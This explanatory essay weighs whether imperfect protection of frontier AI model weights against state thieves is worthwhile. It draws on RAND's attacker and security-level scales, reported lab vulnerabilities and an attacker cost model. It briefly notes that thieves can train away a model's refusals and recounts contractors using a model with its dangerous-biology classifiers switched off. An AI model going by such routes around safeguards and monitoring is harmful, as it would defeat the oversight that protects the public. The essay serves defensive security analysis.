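# Does Imperfect Security for AI Model Weights Still Matter?

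## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and how protection is graded

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, has a fixed design, called its architecture, and a very long list of weights. Together, these determine what the model outputs for any input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who can read the files can copy them.

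Developers of the most capable models mostly keep these files secret, both to protect their investment in research and computing and to protect the public. A model that can find flaws in software or advise on work with pathogens is also useful to criminals and hostile governments. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off customers responsible for it.

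No developer can reliably keep its model weights from one of the world's most capable states if that state is determined to get them. Some conclude that withholding the weights is pointless and that publishing them for anyone to download adds no danger, because the adversary who matters most will get them regardless. Others reply that even imperfect security makes theft costly, risky and slow, and reduces the number of attackers who can manage it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a stolen copy can be used for and who could steal one.

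### What a stolen copy is good for

The usual reference is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which a team at the American research organisation published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. The team concentrated on weights, out of everything an AI company might want to protect, because they condense all the costly inputs to a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Someone who takes the finished weights skips that bill and needs only two further things. One is the architecture, a far smaller piece of information that many more employees know, and that a thief might work out from the structure of the weights anyway. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.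 (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process; a thousand make about 750 words.)

That price assumes suitable hardware. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the front of the field, take up terabytes, which is too much for a laptop, so a thief without a cluster of AI chips would have to rent one. This is a small obstacle for a state but may be a serious one for a lone hacker.

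Most of the danger comes from the thief's ability to use the model without the developer's permission. A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send text in and get text back. It uses classifiers, which are smaller programs, to screen this traffic for dangerous requests. It also logs use and closes accounts. A thief who runs a stolen copy of the weights faces none of these safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has a broader set of blocking classifiers and Mythos 5 is available only to invited users, so a thief who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. The model's trained habit of refusing certain requests is part of the weights, but a thief can remove it with further training. RAND (2024) accordingly judged it "eminently feasible" for a thief to abuse a model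 without restrictions or monitoring.

A thief may also get a more capable model than any customer can buy. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it was keeping a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 for internal use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, notes that access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind it.

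Theft and open release both put a copy of the weights outside the developer's control, but they differ in who gets a copy. A theft adds one holder, who usually has good reason to keep quiet about it, both to hide the operation and to keep rivals from sharing in the gain. A second thief would have to mount a separate operation, against a developer who may have improved its defences since the first. Open release means publishing the weights for download, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and the developer can't take it back. RAND noted that once a model is public, there is no value in securing particular copies of it. A theft can lead to a release if the thief posts the files or loses them to somebody careless, but a state that has paid for an exclusive copy will try to prevent that.

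### Five grades of attack

RAND grades the operations that could carry out such a theft on a scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Because the scale grades operations rather than organisations, the same intelligence service can appear at more than one point on it, depending on how badly it wants the target. Each grade covers operations roughly as capable as the one described in its row of the table, or less capable.

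| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
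| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has much less) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
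| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of their highest priorities |

A "top-tier state" here means a state that can mount an OC5 operation. Such states can run hundreds of OC4 operations a year, but they can run OC5 operations only rarely.

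The budget rises unevenly between grades. It increases tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, with the last increase also the largest in absolute terms. These budgets understate the difference between grades because they cover only the specific operation. A state also has existing taps on communications networks, a stock of hacking tools and trained officers, none of which are counted in the $10 million or the $1 billion. RAND's team described the grades as thresholds along a continuum, so they don't represent five separate kinds of attacker.

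OC3 combines two different kinds of attacker: criminal gangs, which have skill and equipment but start without inside access, and insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grievance, who may have no hacking skill. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either takes about the same level of investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap.

RAND's team listed 38 attack techniques and worked with its experts to score how feasible each was for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. Social engineering, which mostly means tricking an employee, scores 3 for amateurs. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and 4 for OC3. Finding a single zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the vendor, so that no patch exists) also scores 4 at OC3, but having a ready supply of them scores only 2 at OC3,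 4 at OC4 and 5 at OC5. Getting one's own agent hired by the target scores 1 for every grade up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Roughly, criminals can match states at techniques that need a few clever people and some money, but fall behind at those that need an institution able to plan for years.

The experts counted a technique as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when several further steps remained, so these numbers are not the chance of stealing a model. They also assumed that the victim was an ordinary technology company with only basic security. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the two grades that matter most to the argument over imperfect security.

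### Five levels of protection

RAND also defined five security levels for defenders, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the grade of operation a system should withstand and has a benchmark list of security measures. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system includes everything from SL1 to SL3. The table quotes RAND's wording for how strong an assurance of protection each level provides.

| Level | Operations to withstand | RAND's wording | Some measures that first appear here |
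|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | "can likely thwart" | Multifactor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | OC2 | "can likely thwart most" | Weights on servers only, logging of all sensitive interactions, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | OC3 | "can likely thwart" | Central weight storage, software interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
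| SL4 | OC4 | "can likely thwart most" | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave it, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | A completely isolated network for storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND does not say that any security level will stop an attacker, though people often talk as though a level either stops an attacker or doesn't. It defines SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop the attackers each level is meant for. The definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most OC5 operations. That claim could be wrong, and even if it is right, some operations could still succeed. So a company that reached SL5 would still have no guarantee against a top-tier state. If the lack of a guarantee made security useless, every level on the scale would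 be useless, including SL1.

A system that would probably stop a single attack can still be likely to fail against many. Suppose it stops nine out of ten operations of a certain grade. If attackers try ten such operations, and each has an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The nine-in-ten figure is only an illustration, because RAND attached no number to "likely". Real attempts are also hardly independent, since a defender who catches one will look for others.

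A company's security level also depends on its weakest defense. RAND stressed that extra effort against one route, such as hacking, does not make up for neglecting another, such as bribery or a break-in. A company could have most of the SL4 measures and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It also judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not feasibly defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts behind the scale disagreed widely about its upper end. At the extremes, some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. If the second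 group is right, the case for pursuing SL5 is weak, regardless of the case for SL3 and SL4. The disagreement is unresolved, and the evidence that could resolve it is mostly classified or doesn't exist. RAND has nonetheless kept using the scale, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both sets of definitions unchanged in 2026.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same report as placing them below SL3. That is closer to the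 view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices and told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of unreleased models, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The lack of access is a reasonable complaint, because much of what separates SL2 from SL3 is invisible from outside, such as how few employees can reach the weights, or whether the software they use to reach them would stop them from copying the whole file. But a reviewer who has to infer such things could rate security too high as well as too low.

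The complaint matters much less for states, because Anthropic has conceded the point there. Faisal recounts that in its August 2026 risk report, the company placed sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with nation-state attackers using novel chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets the security standard needed for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to meet that standard.

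The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may also bear on the disputed part. RAND's OC3 includes insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, and the reported wording doesn't make clear whether Anthropic's exclusion covers someone like that. If it does, then by its own account the company falls short of the insider half of SL3, however well it keeps criminals out. If it covers only employees trained and equipped by a foreign intelligence service, the exclusion is compatible with SL3.

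Critics think the companies could do better. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security, and thought the government should require more of them. The labs do seem to be making some effort, as *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that they were recruiting from the intelligence agencies, and OpenAI reportedly from the CIA.

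If these assessments are about right, the two companies can expect to stop most criminals but can't promise to stop even a routine state operation, let alone a top-priority one. The argument over imperfect security matters most in practice for companies in this position.

### What the public record shows

No one has publicly confirmed that an attacker broke into a frontier developer and took its weights. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, found no confirmed case as of December 2025, and none has become public since. The December 2026 reviews are about vulnerability, and Faisal's account of them mentions no theft.

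Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2024, RAND counted at least one and perhaps two irreversible leaks of leading models: a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both developers had already given copies to selected outsiders, and the files spread from there without a break-in. These cases are weak evidence of how well a guarded system resists theft, but they show that a public leak is as permanent as a deliberate release.

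Other incidents gave outsiders information or access without giving them the weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology (*Closing the AI Security Gap*). In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Nobody took weights or breached the core networks. This was apparently the unauthorised access through a vendor that Anthropic had confirmed it was investigating,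 according to The Week's *AI arms race*.

Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors were still using the model on a system that Anthropic controlled, so they lost access when the company closed the route. If they had copied the weights instead, Anthropic could not have cut off their access this way.

The absence of any confirmed theft is fair evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that states have not. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the model, extort the developer or rent out access, all of which tend to attract notice. A state could quietly run a stolen copy on its own machines, and the public record would look the same as it does now. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.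 RAND also noted that most intrusions by such advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

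## The argument that imperfect security is pointless

Some people think that if a top-tier state can steal the weights of any model it badly wants, a developer gains nothing by guarding them. They usually say so in a sentence or two while making another point about open models. The reasoning is easier to judge when written out, so a strong version follows.

1. No security that an AI developer can achieve will stop a determined top-tier state from stealing its model weights.
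2. So that state will obtain the weights.
3. That state is the recipient to worry about, since it has the computing power, the staff and the motive to do great harm with a frontier model.
4. So withholding the weights buys no safety, and only deprives allies, startups and researchers of the model.

The impossibility argument holds that open release adds no danger, because the attackers who matter most could steal the weights anyway. Its appeal is obvious, since security that stops everyone except those attackers isn't worth much. Anthropic, for one, concedes that its present safeguards would not stop the most capable states.

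But the third premise is ambiguous, because "the recipient to worry about" could mean the most dangerous recipient or the only dangerous one. If the state is merely the most dangerous, the conclusion doesn't follow, since open release also gives the model to many other people, some of whom will do harm with it. The argument reaches "no danger" only if those people add no danger, or if defenders with the same model cancel out whatever danger they add. The complaint about allies and startups doesn't depend on theft. Closed models would shut researchers out even if their security were perfect, so a reader can agree with that complaint and still reject the rest of the argument.

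### Zuckerberg's letter and Miotti's reply

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In July 2024, when Meta published the weights of its latest Llama models, he published a letter defending the practice. Responding to the worry that open release would give China the most powerful models, he wrote that closing models off "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies." He argued that Chinese spies are skilled and that "most tech companies are far from" being secure enough to keep advanced weights from them. He thought a world of only closed models would most likely leave the leading ones with "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries", while "startups, universities, and small businesses miss out on opportunities." He also wrote that confining American developers to closed models made it more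 likely that the United States would not lead at all.

That passage contains most of the impossibility argument. The word "only" matters because a policy that only disadvantages one's own side has no safety benefit to offset the disadvantage. Elsewhere in the letter, Zuckerberg addressed the other possible recipients, arguing that governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to police "less sophisticated actors" as long as everyone had similar generations of models. Without some such argument, he would have no reason to base his conclusion on the rival state alone.

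Two of the critics Time interviewed attacked that part. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, pointed out that large actors are not all benevolent. He also said that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are much more dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources, which are poorly placed to police anyone. Andrea Miotti, executive director of the AI safety group Control AI, doubted that defenders could keep up even with equal tools. He said a virus can kill within days, while deploying a treatment can take years.

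Miotti also answered the point about theft, telling Time that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free."

It's a good line, but it doesn't refute the argument. If China is certain to get the weights, then giving them away saves China the effort of stealing them and changes little else about what China can do. Someone who firmly believes the second premise can accept that. The reply works only if theft is uncertain, if the effort it takes matters, or if some of the "hostile actors" could never have stolen the weights themselves. Those points are in dispute, and the reply doesn't settle them.

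Miotti does show that weights being "easily stolen" is as good a reason to improve security as to abandon it. Zuckerberg's claim that most companies are far from the necessary level of security implies that such a level exists and that a company could get closer to it. His "will not work" is a prediction, and the poor state of security in 2024 is not enough to support it.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

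Zuckerberg has not consistently held that open release adds no danger. According to Fortune (2025), he said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI capabilities might make it unsafe to open-source a model. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*). Such care would achieve nothing if rival states were going to get every model anyway and no other recipient mattered, so Zuckerberg must have thought that release could add some danger beyond what theft would bring.

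By August 2026 Zuckerberg was again arguing for openness. Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and according to Fortune (2026) it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In an accompanying essay, described in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), he warned against leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few companies, institutions or governments. He also defended distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. These arguments concern who should hold power and how the United States should compete, and their strength does not depend on whether weights can be stolen.

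The biggest public statement of 2026 is an industry letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Well over a hundred companies signed it, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter mainly argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition, give customers control over their own data and let defenders work with models as capable as the attackers'. It does not make the impossibility argument, because it never claims that rivals will steal closed weights anyway. The closest it comes is a remark that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." It uses this to argue that closed models are not automatically safe, a much weaker claim than that guarding them is futile.

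The signatories also grant that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Someone who fully accepted the impossibility argument would not need to concede this. The letter is therefore evidence of broad support for open models, but not that its signatories think theft makes release harmless.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay written the following month, summarises a popular argument among supporters that bad people will get open-weights AI regardless, and good people can use it to defend themselves. Although this resembles the theft argument, it presumably concerns models that other developers, many of them Chinese, already publish, which criminals can download without stealing anything. The argument therefore applies only to abilities that the best open model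 already has, and the essay puts that model about six months behind the closed frontier. A company can't use the argument to justify publishing a more capable model.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz came closer to the theft argument in April 2026. According to *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the firm's summary of remarks by its co-founder, "keeping secrets was always a delusion" because of the number of Chinese nationals at Google and OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because the nationality of a company's staff doesn't show that any of them passes secrets to a government. The word "secrets" also covers both ideas, which an engineer can memorise, and weights, which run to terabytes. A company might fail to keep its ideas secret and still protect its weights.

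### Other conclusions from the same premise

The premise that states can steal weights doesn't support open release in particular. In March 2024 Marc Andreessen, the other founder of a16z, called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and wrote that the obvious conclusion was that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized." Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal the company's intellectual property. Hetzner (2024) explains in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* that Andreessen then clarified that he didn't want the government to step in. He was mocking closed development, particularly the investor Vinod Khosla, who had defended OpenAI's decision to publish less of its research.

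Still, the inference Andreessen was mocking is sensible. If a hostile state must not have something and a private company can't guard it, the government could guard it instead. RAND makes a milder version of this point when it says that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community. That help wouldn't require nationalisation, since an agency can share intelligence and expertise with a company it doesn't own.

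A person could also conclude that nobody should build such a model, which arguably follows more directly than open release does. If theft is certain and a stolen model would be a disaster, the developer can avoid the disaster by not training the model. The obvious reply is that the rival would soon build an equivalent itself, but theft then matters much less to the argument, because the rival would get the abilities with or without a leak.

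Using this argument to defend open release creates a tension. Under the third premise, the rival state is the recipient to fear, yet the conclusion is that we can live with that state having the model while everyone else enjoys the benefits. These can both be true if the harm is moderate or if wide access strengthens the defence enough, but a defender of open release has to show that one of these conditions holds, and the certainty of theft is not evidence for either.

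### Impossible, unaffordable or not yet done

How much of this argument holds depends on what "no achievable security" means. It might mean that security against a top-tier state is impossible in principle, that it is possible only at a cost no developer could bear, or just that no developer has achieved it so far. People easily confuse these claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

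The claim that no one has achieved it so far is the best supported, both by RAND's 2024 verdict on SL5 and by the December 2026 reviews that Faisal describes. It is also the weakest reason to think that imperfect security is pointless. Poor security today is a reason to expect theft today, but whether a company should keep trying depends on what it could achieve with more money and time.

If it were impossible in principle to protect model weights, that would settle the question, or nearly settle it. In one sense it is impossible, because RAND's list of attack techniques includes armed break-ins and military takeover, and no company can outfight an army. But a state that sends soldiers into a data centre gives up secrecy and has to deal with the response of the country it attacked. The more interesting claim is that a secret operation will always succeed. RAND provides some support for this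 claim. It lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. It also expects capable states to have methods that defenders have never heard of.

These cases show that money and effort don't guarantee safety, but not that every well-defended target is breached, since history rarely records attacks that failed or that nobody noticed. RAND's description of SL5 also counts against the claim that strong security is impossible in principle. Several of the required measures had yet to be developed in 2024, but RAND deliberately left out anything that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. By that account, the obstacle is years of engineering, though even a finished SL5 system would not guarantee security.

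RAND's experts disagreed about the top of the scale, and their disagreement affects whether the first premise is true. Some believed that SL3 suffices against every attacker. If so, the leading companies are close to being safe from everyone, and the premise is already nearly false. Others believed that no system can significantly hinder an OC5 operation, which would make the premise true however much companies spend on security.

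Counting the experts on each side can't settle the question either, because RAND didn't report how many of its 32 interviewees held each of the extreme views. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two studied insider threats. RAND also didn't report whether the government specialists, who may know the most about what top-tier states can do, tended toward one view.

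It did report where the disagreement began. The experts largely converged on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed only over details at SL3. Above that they argued about quite basic matters:

- **Access to the weights.** Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.
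- **Limits on output.** Some considered a cap on how fast data can leave the system an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work. Others considered it both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

The most controversial measures were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture, so part of the dispute was about whether strong security is worth that harm rather than whether it is possible.

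Many experts independently regarded confidential computing as a major improvement that was feasible in the near term, though not ready for production in mid-2024. This technology protects data inside the processor while it is being used, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. The experts' agreement suggests that few of them thought all effort was futile. It is weaker evidence about OC5, because a measure can be a major improvement against ordinary state operations and still fail against a rare billion-dollar one.

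### Brundage on "security doomers"

In his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses "security doomer" half-jokingly for people who think nobody can protect AI systems from theft by sophisticated state attackers, and for people who think that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them, but he calls their perspective reasonable and spends about half the essay explaining why.

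Part of his explanation is that attackers have the advantage, because they have many ways in and have to succeed only once. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's closely guarded enrichment plant at Natanz with Stuxnet, an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

The rest concerns money and competition. When Brundage wrote, no company led its closest competitor in large language models by more than a few months. A company couldn't sustain a security measure that halved the speed of its research or annoyed its researchers into joining a rival. Requiring a security clearance from everyone would exclude many of the non-citizens on whom American developers depend. A theft the public never heard about might also do the developer no harm, even though it harmed users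 and national security. Each company therefore does what it thinks its budget and competitive position allow. Brundage expected that this wouldn't stop sophisticated states, and he noted that some doomers end up hoping for something like mutually assured destruction between rivals instead.

His answer is to concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models and give up on guarding most algorithmic ideas, which are easy to remember and take a sentence or two to pass on. Weights are bulky, and hardly anyone needs to read them directly. Researchers and customers mostly need to send something to the model and get an answer back, and a data centre can allow that traffic while blocking or slowing everything else.

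Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, which is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of plain text. Copying the whole model through that channel would take about 23 days, even if the thief used its full capacity. That would stop a quick raid, but an OC5 operation can last for years and could spread the copying over months. So a speed limit has to come with checks on what is leaving. In Brundage's sketch, only approved kinds of queries and responses would pass, up to a daily volume, and anything unusual would set off a careful review. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights, guards would watch anyone who came near the chips, and well-funded testers would repeatedly try to break in.

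To spread the cost, he would have governments and philanthropists fund confidential computing and public designs for secure interfaces, which every developer could then reuse. The aim is to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. This standard is lower than making theft impossible, but it is the relevant one if the thief is a state that would choose the cheaper option.

Brundage's precedents are less convincing than his engineering arguments. He points out that no terrorist has destroyed New York or San Francisco with a stolen nuclear weapon. But the states best able to steal a bomb could build one, so this record mostly shows success against weaker thieves. A top-tier state did want the know-how, and Hetzner recounts that Soviet spies got it from Los Alamos. Weights resemble the know-how in that a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Brundage's other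 example, the private keys behind secure internet connections, is closer. Some of these keys would be worth billions to a thief, and their owners routinely keep them safe. But a key is tiny and can sit in a sealed device, whereas a popular model runs on many chips all day.

Brundage says he has "yet to see an argument as to why it's impossible" to keep weights from a top-tier state. His essay doesn't prove that it's possible, and he doesn't say it does. That is a fair reply to people who say it is impossible in principle, but people who think it is unaffordable can answer that his plan needs government money and cooperation between competitors, and that companies might not get either in time.

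### Three steps to test

Even if a top-tier state can beat any achievable security, concluding that open release adds no danger requires three more steps.

The first premise is about what states can do, and the second is about what will happen. States mount OC5 operations rarely and for only a handful of priorities, so for one to take a given model, officials must choose that model over other targets and the operation must succeed. There is clearly demand for American models. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But a firm with a stolen copy of a model would have little reason to collect its outputs on that scale, so the campaigns are a hint that those firms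 lacked the weights, though an intelligence service could have a copy and not share it.

A state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, whereas open release also supplies the states, gangs and individuals who could not have stolen it. Zuckerberg's answer was that larger actors would keep the smaller ones in check, so the argument's step from "one" to "all" depends on that claim.

The argument treats "eventually" as "now", but its second premise has no date in it. A top-priority operation to steal a model may take years, while a published model is available the same day. If a state obtains a model two years after training finished, security has kept the state from using it for those two years, and by then the model may be well behind the frontier.

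## The argument from cost: how an attacker decides

A state that can steal a model still has to decide whether to try. The operation will take money and skilled people, it may fail, and the victim may find out. The cost-raising argument for imperfect security is that some attackers who could beat the defences may decide the attempt isn't worth making.

### The decision rule

Suppose an attacker compares what it expects to gain from an operation with what it expects to give up. It goes ahead if

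pV − C − qL − O > 0

where

- p is the chance that the operation gets the weights,
- V is what the weights are worth to this attacker,
- C is the outlay on the operation,
- q is the chance of exposure, meaning that the victim or somebody else discovers the operation,
- L is what the attacker loses if that happens, such as burned access or a diplomatic row,
- O is the value of what the same team would otherwise have done.

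Deterrence theorists use a similar calculation. Schaub finds the expected value of an outcome by subtracting its costs from its benefits and multiplying the result by the outcome's probability. The rule here multiplies only the gain by the chance of success, because attackers who fail have still spent the money and time.

O is the easiest term to overlook. A state has a limited number of first-rate hackers, and those working on an AI company can't also work on a foreign ministry or a missile programme. C is easy to overestimate. An analyst might price an attack by what its tools would cost to buy, such as $500,000 for a way to take over the Chrome browser. RAND points out that states build such tools once and use them repeatedly, so one more operation costs much less than developing everything it needs.

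The rule applies only to attackers who could mount the operation. A teenager might value the weights highly but have no way to get them.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up, in millions of dollars, to show how the rule behaves.

| | Weak security | Stronger security |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Outlay, C | 50 | 150 |
| Chance of exposure, q | 0.3 | 0.6 |
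| Loss if exposed, L | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other work given up, O | 200 | 400 |
| Result for an attacker with V = 2,000 | +650 | −550 |
| Result for an attacker with V = 10,000 | +5,450 | +1,850 |

The attacker who values the weights at 2,000 expects to gain 0.6 × 2,000, or 1,200, against weak security. Subtracting 50 for the outlay, 300 for the risk of exposure and 200 for other work leaves 650, so it attacks. Against stronger security, it expects to gain only 0.3 × 2,000, or 600. Subtracting 150, 600 and 400 for the same three items leaves a loss of 550, so it does not attack. The stronger security deters this attacker even though an attempt would still have a 30% chance of success.

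The improvement worsens this attacker's result by 1,200. Half of that comes from the lower chance of success, and the other half from exposure (300), other work (200) and the outlay (100). The developer had to change both halves to make the attack unprofitable, because halving p alone or raising the other three alone would have left the attacker 50 ahead.

The attacker who values the weights at 10,000 goes ahead in either case. Dividing the total costs by p gives the break-even value, above which theft is worthwhile. This is about 917 with weak security and about 3,833 with stronger security, so the improvement deters only attackers whose V lies between those two figures. If every attacker had a V of either 500 or 10,000, the developer's spending would deter no one, because the first group would not attack even with weak security and the second would attack despite the improvement.

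The example also understates the developer's problem, because it fixes the attacker's budget. An attacker with more to gain will spend more to improve its chances. Suppose another 500 would raise p from 0.3 to 0.5 against the stronger security. The attacker with a V of 10,000 would pay it, since its result would rise from 1,850 to 3,350. The attacker with a V of 2,000 would not, since its loss would grow from 550 to 650. The same defence will therefore be weaker in practice against the attacker who values the weights more.

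### Preventing, deterring, delaying and detecting theft

People often speak of security "stopping" theft, which runs together several effects that appear in different parts of the rule.

Security prevents a theft when an attacker tries and fails, which a low p makes more likely. It deters a theft when the attacker calculates that an attack isn't worth trying. The stronger security doesn't deter the attacker with a V of 10,000, but it still helps because the attack now fails 70 percent of the time instead of 40 percent.

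A low chance of success protects the weights less if the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, two independent attempts have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a theft might lead the labs to tighten security so much that attackers get only "one chance", though he adds that he wouldn't be surprised if they got many.

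Delay affects the rule only indirectly, because the rule has no term for time. A slower operation ties up the attacker's team for longer, which raises O, and delivers an older model, which usually lowers V. Even if neither change is large enough to deter the attacker, the delay gives everyone else more time before the attacker has the weights.

Detection raises q, and if it comes early enough it also lowers p, because the defender can remove the intruder before he reaches the weights. Late detection is worth less for weights than for many other secrets. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed the idea that a reliable record of a breach could sometimes replace elaborate defences. An army that knows the enemy has its battle plan can draw up another one, which makes the stolen plan worthless. A developer that discovers its model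 has been stolen can't disable the copy, but it can warn the government, prepare for misuse and close the route the attacker used, and the attacker may face L.

### Work factor and deterrence by denial

Saltzer and Schroeder also described an early version of the cost-raising argument, which they took from analysts of physical security. The "work factor" of a protection is the cost of getting round it, and the principle is to compare that cost with the likely attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, whose adequacy depends on the attacker. It has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities, which may be enough to defeat someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second will get through them all in under half a second.

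They thought the principle applied only imperfectly to computers. An attacker who has no way to wear down a well-designed mechanism may wait for a hardware failure or look for a mistake in its implementation, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. Weights raise the same difficulty, since a thief is unlikely to guess the key to an encrypted file but may find an unencrypted copy or bribe an employee who needs money. The theoretical strength of the encryption is a poor guide to the cost of either.

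The decision rule compares the cost of an attack with what the attacker would gain, rather than with the attacker's resources, as work factor does. This changes whether a defence counts as adequate against top-tier states. A state that can pay for a billion-dollar operation can afford to attack almost any target, so hardly any defence looks adequate if we consider only the state's resources. But it can't attack every target, and it will leave alone many that it could afford to attack.

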